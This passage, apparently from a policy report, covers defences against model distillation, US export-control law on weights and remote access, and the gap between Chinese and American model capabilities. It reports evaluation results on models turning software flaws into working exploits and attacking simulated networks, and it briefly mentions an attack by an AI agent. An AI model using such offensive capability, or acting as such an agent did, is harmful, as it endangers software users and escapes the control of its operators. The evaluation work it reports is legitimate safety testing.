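Other defences leave the reasoning visible but make it less useful for training another model. One early method, antidistillation sampling, uses a small stand-in for the rival's model (the student) to predict which words would help it learn most. The model being copied (the teacher) then favours other plausible words. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that in one test on school mathematics, this reduced a student's performance by about 38 percent. The method also reduced the teacher's own accuracy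 by more than 19 percent, which few customers would accept.

A defended model can also give the right answer after nonsensical reasoning. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes cases in which the reasoning contained meaningless tokens or mixed several languages. A test that checked only answers would miss this damage, but the text would be useless to a researcher studying how the model reasons.

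Allouah and colleagues found that such defences also look stronger in tests than they are. Earlier tests assumed that a student would learn equally from every answer. A real rival could concentrate on the most useful ones, for example by giving each answer a training weight in proportion to:

exp(*η* × *v*)

Here *v* measures how much an answer helps the student on the task it is being trained on, and *η* sets how strongly the training favours more helpful answers. If *η* is 2, an answer with *v* = 1 gets about seven times the weight of one with *v* = 0. This simple change raised students' accuracy by roughly half against the best existing defences, so a student that would have solved 20 percent of the problems would solve about 30 percent.

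In the paper's mathematical model, the best defence reduces an answer's probability by a factor of exp(−*λ* × *v*), where *λ* is the strength of the defence. A student whose selectivity, *η*, equals *λ* would cancel the defence exactly. In practice, the student can only give more weight to answers it has received, so a defence that completely suppresses the best answers can still work, though those are often the answers paying customers want most.

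The researchers' own defence also combines the teacher with a stand-in student, but generating an answer takes about 1.6 times as long as usual, compared with 2.9 times for the leading alternative. It produced clearer reasoning too, though the researchers still concluded that strong distillation is hard to stop.

Developers can instead rewrite the reasoning after the model has finished. Ding and colleagues removed the model's remarks to itself and reordered its intermediate conclusions, which disrupted distillation but kept most of the information for human readers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that rewriting harmed student models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, while instructing the teacher to write less useful reasoning had almost no effect. Allouah and colleagues warn that rewriting can considerably reduce the quality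 of the reasoning.

The remaining approach is to identify distillers and treat them differently. Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive requests about the same narrow ability, but many safety evaluations also fit this description. A researcher measuring how reliably a model refuses to help with hacking may send it 10,000 variations of the same request. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every common method of distillation has harmless uses, which makes detection difficult.

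Distillers often exploited educational accounts and security research programmes, so Anthropic has already tightened its checks on both. Stricter checks will probably most affect researchers without the backing of a well-known institution, and Chinese researchers, whose country Anthropic doesn't serve commercially.

More troublingly, the three American agencies advised companies to alter the answers they give suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer who was wrongly suspected would receive worse answers and have no way to know. A safety researcher who was wrongly suspected could publish measurements of a model that nobody else uses. If the altered answers made the model seem less capable, the researcher might report that it was safe.

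American and Chinese testers would face this problem in any joint evaluation. A developer could avoid it by registering the test in advance and exempting it from such defences, but would then need to limit what the testers took home. In the previous section's example of 200 simulated networks, one attempt at each with a budget of 50 million tokens would produce up to 10 billion tokens of records. That approaches the low estimate for all the exchanges in Anthropic's February report, although much of the records would be the model rereading its earlier work. The developer could let the testers read the full records on its own computers and take away only scores and short excerpts.

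## What United States export-control law can restrict

American export controls apply to goods, software and technology that leave the country or that foreigners obtain inside it. Source code and copies of a model's weights, which two laboratories might exchange, easily fit this description. Answers from a model that stays on American computers fit it poorly, but in June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off foreign access to two American models.

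The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR apply to all items in the United States and all American-origin items abroad, with certain exclusions.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing an export licence. Whether it needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS lists sensitive items on the Commerce Control List and classes everything else subject to the EAR as "EAR99", which exporters can usually send abroad without a licence. A laboratory that wants to send something to China therefore has to find out whether the EAR apply to it and, if they do, whether the export needs a licence.

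### Papers, tests and conversations

Section 734.7 excludes published technology and software from the EAR. A work counts as published once the public can get it and is free to share it further, for example from an open library, at an open conference or on a public website. An American researcher can therefore send a Chinese colleague a published paper on controlling AI systems, or a benchmark that anyone can download. The exclusion also covers published papers on training stronger models.

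Before publication, authors may also send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or the organisers of an open conference, as long as they intend it to become public if accepted.

Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. The EAR define fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Suppose a team at an American university finds a better way to detect when a model is deliberately failing a test. If the team is free to publish the method and intends to, it can discuss the method with a Chinese university before writing the paper.

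The team could still lose the exclusion if its contract let a company sponsoring the work block publication for commercial reasons, which would bring the method under the EAR. The company could check the paper for its own trade secrets without affecting the exclusion. The exclusion also doesn't cover controlled technology given to the team for the research, so any controlled source code the company lent the team would remain controlled.

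American and Chinese laboratories that built a hacking test together would probably want to keep the questions secret so that nobody could train a model on them. Once they decided to do that, the test would no longer count as fundamental research and would become subject to the EAR. Posting the questions on a public website would keep the test outside the EAR but make it much less useful.

Even so, the laboratories might not need a licence. Ordinary test questions would probably be EAR99, so the main obstacle would be a Chinese partner on a government blacklist or a prohibited use. A test that included controlled software, such as some code-breaking and digital forensics tools, would be harder to share. Nuclear questions could also come under the Energy Department's separate controls on technology for producing special nuclear materials. If the laboratories were unsure how the EAR applied,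 they could ask BIS to classify the test before they exchanged it.

Under section 734.13, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States also counts as an export. This "deemed export" is treated as going to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation, an email or a look at a screen can count as a release if it reveals the technology. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons.

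Suppose a Chinese doctoral student in California discusses a published safety paper with an adviser, takes a course from the university catalogue and helps with an experiment that the group will publish. None of this is a deemed export. If the student then interns at an AI company and reads its unpublished training code, the law treats the company as having exported the code to China. The company would need a licence if sending the same code to Beijing would require one.

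A separate exclusion lets people exchange EAR99 technology to develop or apply a standard that is public or that they intend to publish. It would probably cover a shared procedure for reporting AI incidents. It might also cover some methods for testing models, because it extends to checking whether products meet a standard.

### The short life of the control on model weights

The EAR treat a model's weights like a published paper once the developer posts them for anyone to download and redistribute, however capable the model is. Weights released under terms that limit who can redistribute them might not meet the definition of "published".

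BIS still controls some files under the EAR after someone posts them online, including computer files that are ready to make a firearm frame and some encryption software. It could in principle do the same for model weights, but the control it wrote for weights in January 2025 did not cover published weights.

That control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and AI models that the Biden administration issued in its last days. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* gave model weights their own entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091 (an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN, identifies each entry). The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. A common approximation shows how large that is:

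training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 used about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 3 percent of the threshold. The threshold was based on how much computing a developer used, so a developer with more efficient methods could build a strong model while staying below it.

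The control also exempted closed models weaker than the best model with published weights. If another developer published the weights of a stronger model, an American company would no longer need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The control would therefore have covered less as open models improved.

BIS also applied the control to some foreign models. If a company in another country trained a covered model in a data centre that used controlled American chips, the weights were subject to the EAR wherever the company sent them. Fine-tuning or compressing the model did not exempt it.

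The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters generally did not have to comply until 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS officials had instructions not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

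The announcement left the legal position unclear for eighteen months. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the announcement was not a final action, because Commerce had only begun to rescind the rule. The control on weights stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, and the April 2026 text of the EAR still contained the part on foreign models. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the GAO nevertheless treated the instruction not to enforce the rule as itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. BIS had not submitted the instruction.

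BIS removed the control in a rule that it filed on 16 November 2026 and that took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The new rule deletes both ECCN 4E091 and the related provision on foreign models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

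The United States no longer has an export control written specifically for model weights. Unpublished American weights are still subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and Commerce can require a licence because of who will receive them or how they will be used. It can also impose a licence requirement by sending a company a letter. But no rule written for model weights would stop an American company from giving its closed weights to an ordinary civilian laboratory in China. For now, the leading companies' commercial interest in protecting their weights probably does more to keep them from Chinese rivals than any export control on weights does.

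Encrypting the weights wouldn't necessarily avoid the EAR. Sending or storing suitably encrypted technology doesn't count as an export, but this exception doesn't cover files intentionally stored in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. If an American and a Chinese laboratory ran a joint test on a protected processor in Shanghai, the American laboratory couldn't rely on the exception for the weights it stored there.

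### Controls on rented chips

The November rule mainly restricts computing power. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but many rented time on them in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop them from using these rentals to get around the chip controls. It added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

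Under the new section 744.24, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The same applies if the data centre's customers are from Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre starts providing that much after the chips arrive, its operator needs a licence to continue.

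The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this for each chip by doubling the peak number of multiply-and-add operations it can do per second, in trillions, and multiplying the result by the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts an NVIDIA H100 chip at 15,832 units, so the limit is:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

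A company using the newer B300 chip would reach the limit with 223 chips. BIS counts linked data centres together, so a customer can't avoid the limit by spreading its work across several buildings.

The rule may also cover some uses of a model. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the rule extends to a customer outside China that trains or supplies models for a Chinese end user. A data centre in Singapore might therefore need a licence if an American developer used it to serve a model to Chinese companies and the computing power involved passed the limit. One safety test would probably fall well below that limit. The rule's text also doesn't cover chips in American data centres, because they haven't been exported.

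The rule extends export controls beyond what many lawyers thought BIS could regulate. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access, which suggests BIS doubted that it already had that authority. Congress has not passed the bill.

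BIS now argues that a 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals, including those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. That surprised companies that had relied on the older guidance. BIS can argue that it is regulating exported chips, which it has long controlled, and that renting them to a Chinese company changes their use. But access to a model running on chips in the United States is harder to fit into export law.

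### The order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most advanced models at the time. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all users, including Americans. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the government was concerned about reported ways of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic said these weaknesses were minor and common to other models.

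Commerce had sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a named export. These letters are confidential, and Commerce can send them without first writing a public rule. It has often used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere, including inside the United States.

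Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the journal's blog, examines the two legal provisions the letter cited. One is section 744.22 of the EAR, which restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other is in the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the EAR, and allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

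The first provision fit the order poorly. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to serve a hospital in London, just as it did to serve a Chinese intelligence agency. Commerce also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. The second provision fit the apparent concern better, but an interim control on exports would apply only if using the models involved an export.

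Commerce partly eased the order before withdrawing it on 30 June. Accounts differ on whether Mythos 5 remained restricted afterwards. An October 2026 analysis in the online publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, supports the view that both models returned on 1 July.

The withdrawal ended the restriction but did not settle whether it had been lawful. A week earlier, on 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech, rather than Anthropic, had sued the government in a federal court in Washington. In its complaint, the company disputes that using a model through the cloud amounts to an export.

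Although the episode was brief, it matters for safety exchange because the letter applied equally to people who might copy a model and people who wanted to test its safety. A British researcher measuring how well Fable 5 refused dangerous requests lost access along with everyone else. If Commerce used such letters regularly, a laboratory could plan a joint evaluation with foreign testers and then suddenly lose permission for it.

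### Whether answering a question is an export

The EAR define an export in two main ways: as sending an item out of the United States, or as releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. Commerce's letter relied on both definitions. Harvard Law Review argues that ordinary use of Fable neither transfers the model nor releases its technology.

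A release occurs only when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology, or receives the technology in a spoken or written exchange. A Fable user types a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. BIS also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

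According to the blog, access to the weights themselves is probably a release, since whoever has the weights has the model. An American laboratory might therefore make a deemed export if it let a Chinese employee handle its weights, but it would not if it let that employee use only the finished product.

Commerce's best reply relies on distillation. If the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused did acquire some of Claude's abilities from its answers, Commerce could argue that they had received the technology even without access to the weights.

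The blog responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, the form of software that computers run and people mostly cannot read. The deemed-export rule covers source code, the readable form that programmers write, but excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct some source code from it with a lot of work. According to the blog, if the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't turn object code into a controlled release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't do so for a model's answers.

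The comparison with object code helps most for foreign users inside the United States, because the exclusion doesn't cover object code sent abroad, which is still an export. The exclusion is also an exception that BIS wrote into the rule, and BIS may have had practical reasons for it besides the difficulty of reverse engineering. For users abroad, the stronger argument is that the weights never leave Anthropic's computers.

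Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that Commerce might also argue that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. If a model told a foreign engineer how to build a restricted chip-making machine, the company would release that information by sending the answer, and Commerce would not need to show that access to the model was a release.

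This theory would cover only some answers. Instructions that the model repeated from a public textbook, for example, would probably be outside the EAR because they are already published. The letter also did not rely on this theory. It named the two models, not particular answers, and did not identify any controlled items that the answers might help someone build. The blog adds that answers nobody has yet requested are only potential access.

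Commerce could also point to how the EAR treats software keys, the codes that let someone use a program. BIS controls a key in the same way as the program it unlocks. A password for an AI model looks somewhat similar, except that the user of a software key normally has the program as well, while a model's user doesn't have the model. It is also unclear what control a key to Fable would have inherited, since the control list had no enforced entry for model weights in June 2026.

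The blog's argument is stronger than Commerce's if the letter is read as written, because someone who asks Fable to correct a paragraph doesn't receive the technology behind Fable in any ordinary sense. Commerce would have a better case for a narrower order that barred companies known to distil models from collecting answers in bulk. Even then, a distilled model is only a partial copy, so a court would have to decide how much of the original model's ability must be transferred before its answers count as its technology.

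Anthropic might also have had a defence under the exclusion for published software, which, according to the blog, plausibly applied because the models were widely available. The exclusion would apply more easily to an open-weight model, since Anthropic's subscribers could use Fable but could not obtain or pass on the model itself.

### Bills, blacklists and sanctions

Congress could settle the question by giving BIS clear authority over remote access. According to WilmerHale, Congress has described the Remote Access Security Act as extending export controls to foreign adversaries' use of technologies, "including AI chips", through cloud services. The bill would give BIS a firmer basis for its November rule. If "technologies" included hosted models, the bill might also let BIS stop Chinese laboratories from querying American models to distil them, without treating each answer as a release.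 Like Hawley's bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Under existing law, the government can put companies that distil American models on the Entity List, its main export blacklist. Exporters then need licences to send specified items to those companies, which can make it harder for the companies to get chips and software. But if a model's answer to a user's question doesn't count as an export, blacklisting a Chinese laboratory would not by itself prohibit an American company from selling it access to a model. Blacklisting would also do little to stop a laboratory that opened accounts under false names.

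Financial sanctions are broader than export controls in some ways. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers them, largely under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers transactions in which a foreign national has an interest, as well as exports. The Treasury has already used this law to restrict some cloud services to Russia. It could therefore restrict access to a model without showing that any technology had left the country.

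The Berman Amendment prevents the government from using the emergency law behind sanctions to restrict "informational materials", a limit that does not apply to the EAR. According to the Harvard Law Review, Fable and its answers arguably qualify as such materials, and Legion Legaltech makes a similar claim in its lawsuit. If a court agreed, the Treasury would have trouble using sanctions to block access to AI models, because much of their output is text.

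Scientific conferences have to deal with both sets of rules. In 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, became involved in a dispute over papers from sanctioned institutions. Organisers have little reason under the EAR to refuse such papers, because the regulations restrict what Americans send out, and authors may submit work to an open conference if they intend to publish it. A Chinese university's place on the Entity List doesn't change the status of a published paper.

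Organisers can still worry about sanctions, because handling a submission may involve services or payments as well as the paper itself. Complying with the EAR doesn't exempt anyone from Treasury rules, and different American lists carry different restrictions. An organiser who treated all the lists alike might exclude Chinese safety researchers whom the law would allow to take part. That would be a poor result for the separation proposal, since a published safety paper is among the easiest things for the two countries to share.

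### Published work and safety work

Export law separates published work from unpublished work, while the separation proposal separates safety from capability. Guest and Williams come closest to the legal line when they advise experts to stay with public information. The two lines can give very different results:

| What an American laboratory might share | Treatment under the EAR | Treatment under the separation proposal |
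|---|---|---|
| A new method for training stronger models, posted online | Outside the EAR | Withhold |
| A private method for monitoring a model | Subject to the EAR, but probably needs no licence for most civilian recipients | Share, if it adds little to capability |
| A secret hacking test | Subject to the EAR, and may need a licence if it contains controlled tools | Share the scoring rule and perhaps a few tasks |
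| A strong model's weights, free to download | Outside the EAR | Withhold |
| Closed weights, given to Chinese testers | An export, though no control now names weights | Withhold |
| Answers from a model on American computers | Disputed | Allow supervised tests, but limit bulk collection |

An American company can publish a strong model for anyone in the world to use, including the Chinese armed forces, without an export licence. But before sending an unpublished monitoring method to a single Chinese university, it would have to check the recipient, the intended use and the control list, even if the method made models safer and no more capable.

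This restriction does little harm to many safety methods, since their inventors can publish them. It is a larger problem for work that has to stay secret to be useful, such as hacking tests and reports of unrepaired flaws in a company's safeguards. These are also cases where private contact between American and Chinese laboratories could do the most good.

BIS could make private safety exchange easier by exempting it, and it has written exemptions based on purpose before. The November rule allows Chinese companies to rent large amounts of computing power for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, because BIS considers these less dangerous. BIS could define those systems by what they do, and it excluded any that generate new content. But a safety exemption would be harder to define, because BIS would have to decide, for example, whether it covered mixed methods such as training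 on human ratings.

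## Does withholding weights matter when strong open models exist?

Withholding a model from a rival matters only if the model is better than what the rival already has. Z.ai would gain little if an American laboratory gave it the weights of a model no stronger than its own GLM-5.2, but it would gain far more from the weights of Claude Mythos. The value of withholding depends on how far ahead the best American models are and how long they stay ahead.

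### How large the gap is

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gap in points converts roughly into months:

gap in months ≈ 12 × gap in points / 14

A 10-point gap is about 8.6 months.

Comparing dates directly can give a shorter gap than the formula does. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones that year by an average of 8 points, or four months. The formula converts 8 points to 6.9 months. One reason for the difference is that the best score rises in jumps. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on 20 April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days later. The formula converts that gap to 6.6 months, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had beaten Kimi's score only five months before Kimi came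 out. The scores are also uncertain, and the likely ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap.

The same thing happens on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Yet GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, as yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

Government testers also compare dates. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers gave each model an ability score adjusted for task difficulty, then looked for the American model with a similar score. The UK AI Security Institute compared models on 70 narrow hacking tests, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of the group's findings, includes a separate hacking index.

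| Measurement | Model that trails | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, early 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, general index, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average (from 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, five subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
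| UK institute, hacking, reported by Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The strongest open models are now Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is largely the same as the gap between Chinese and American ones. Neither gap has steadily grown or shrunk. The gap in hacking ability narrowed by the UK institute's tests, which had put it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On the general index, the average gap for open models grew from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

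Rankings change even faster. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Ahmed thinks the gap could grow to nine months. These scores probably come from a newer version of the index than the June scores, since the best Chinese score is lower.

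Bloomberg Intelligence reached nearly the opposite conclusion in October, putting the American lead at a record low of 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). This figure comes from one benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. The difference could be much larger on other tests.

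### What a rival would gain from the weights

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the gap varies by subject. The testers switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
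| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Turning known flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

All three models score close to the maximum in mathematics, so their math scores no longer distinguish them. PortBench separates them well, partly because it is private, so developers can't train on it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

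The weights of Mythos would therefore help Z.ai little in school mathematics but a lot in software engineering and hacking. Mythos was also well ahead of GPT-5.5, a model anyone could pay to use, at turning software flaws into attacks. Anthropic cited this ability when it withheld Mythos from the public.

Kimi K3 was stronger than GLM-5.2 but still lacked the most dangerous hacking skill. In a joint test, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) gave models 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The best American models gained full control of the target, able to run any code they liked, in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

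Withholding American weights doesn't remove the danger from weaker models that are already public. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network that the UK institute uses, in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help if someone gave it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network could be harder to attack.

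GLM-5.3 has also produced attacks on real software. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes for the Firefox browser before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the user. Anyone who wants to do this can download GLM-5.3, even if American laboratories withhold the weights of their own models.

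Withholding a new American model's weights gives Americans time to repair software or prepare defences. If Chinese laboratories are seven months behind, they will probably match the model in about seven months. After that, keeping its weights secret does little good unless it is still ahead in some particular skill.

A Chinese laboratory that obtained the newest weights would skip those months and could train the model further. But it would still lack the methods and computing power behind the next American model, so it might fall behind again.

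Like McGuire, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a long lead so that the United States has time to be careful. He argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and objects that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Qian thinks Americans are anxious about China even though evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind. If no lead ever seems large enough, the argument for withholding has no limit and could also be used against sharing safety work.

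### American policy

The United States has repeatedly considered restricting open weights and decided against it. A July 2024 report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) recommended that the government monitor powerful open models but not restrict them.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares three options: restricting the weights, continuously evaluating the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose the second. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or "that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future", as FedScoop quotes the report.

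NTIA also told the government to track, among other things, how long an ability takes to spread from the leading closed models to open ones, according to the Benton Institute's summary of NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. This measure is close to the gap that Epoch and CAISI now estimate. A laboratory that withheld its weights would gain little time if the gap became very short, but a single open release by a leading laboratory could do more harm if it became long.

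The Trump administration went further and promoted open models. FedScoop (2025) reported that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "leading open models founded on American values" and described their worldwide use as geostrategically valuable. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge.

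Kimi K3 revived the debate in July 2026. Senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. They backed off after Silicon Valley protested, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times. OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared the two companies would lock in their market position.

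The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the White House told AI companies on 4 August that its voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models. The exemption is strange because nobody can recall published weights if a later test finds a danger. Amodei wanted mandatory reviews for both open-weight and closed models.

By mid-October the US government had still not blacklisted Chinese developers of open models over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response: technical defences against distillation, limits on government purchases and support for American competitors.

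### China's support for open release, and its new limits

Xi Jinping endorsed open source in his July speech in Shanghai, but he also asked for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026) warns against considering the endorsement alone in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Chinese regulations on generative AI give development and security equal emphasis, and in August Webster thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them.

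China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. The report relied on anonymous sources, two of whom said any limits might apply only to future models.

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft list of technologies subject to export control. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that developers would need a licence to export the weights, important checkpoints or private training methods of a model that met any one of three conditions:

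- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the top ten in the world on a recognised measure, such as general performance, safety or number of uses.

The first condition uses the same threshold as the American control on weights that Commerce deleted a month later. No released Chinese model is thought to meet it, since the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The other two conditions cover more models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, and its ninth place in September might have met the ranking condition too.

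The draft exempts weights that are already public, so Kimi K3 would stay available. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. It is less clear how the rules would treat new open releases. Since 16 October, companies have had to register certain exports of the listed technologies, and the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract. That question may be meant to cover publishing weights.

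Under China's draft export controls, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The draft thus separates using a model from possessing it, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The columnist Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can cut off its open models, but isn't doing so.

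If Beijing did limit open releases, the case for withholding American weights would not change much. Chinese laboratories would still have their own models, so American weights would be about as useful to them as before. The limits would affect others more, because criminals and small companies would have fewer strong models to download, and American testers would know less about China's best ones.

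### American researchers who use Chinese models

American researchers would also lose working tools. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Lambert writes that weeks after GLM-5.2 came out, AI researchers were still telling him they used it, some on their own institutions' computers. He attributes this to the model's speed and simplicity, and to the fact that a downloaded model doesn't change unexpectedly. This stability is especially useful for safety experiments, because researchers can't repeat a measurement if the developer has since changed the model.

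The evidence on safety researchers is mostly individual cases. The CTF-Dojo hacking experiment used Alibaba's Qwen3, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agent. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, so it could examine a leading Chinese model without asking Z.ai for access. These cases show that Americans get safety benefits from open Chinese models, but not how many researchers depend on them or how easily those researchers could switch to American models such as Olmo 3.

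Chinese developers benefit in turn when Americans study their models. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models tested, and never refused in ten tasks that involved building attacks on software. Z.ai can use these findings to improve its next model. This is already a small exchange of safety work that the two governments didn't have to negotiate.

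Export limits wouldn't remove the Chinese models that researchers have already downloaded, but those models would become outdated. Researchers studying how the newest Chinese systems fail might then have to work through a company's interface, without access to the models' internals. Chinese researchers already face the same limit with American models.

### Between open and closed release

A laboratory can publish a model immediately or keep it secret forever, but it can also delay the release, test the model first, or remove dangerous material from the training data.

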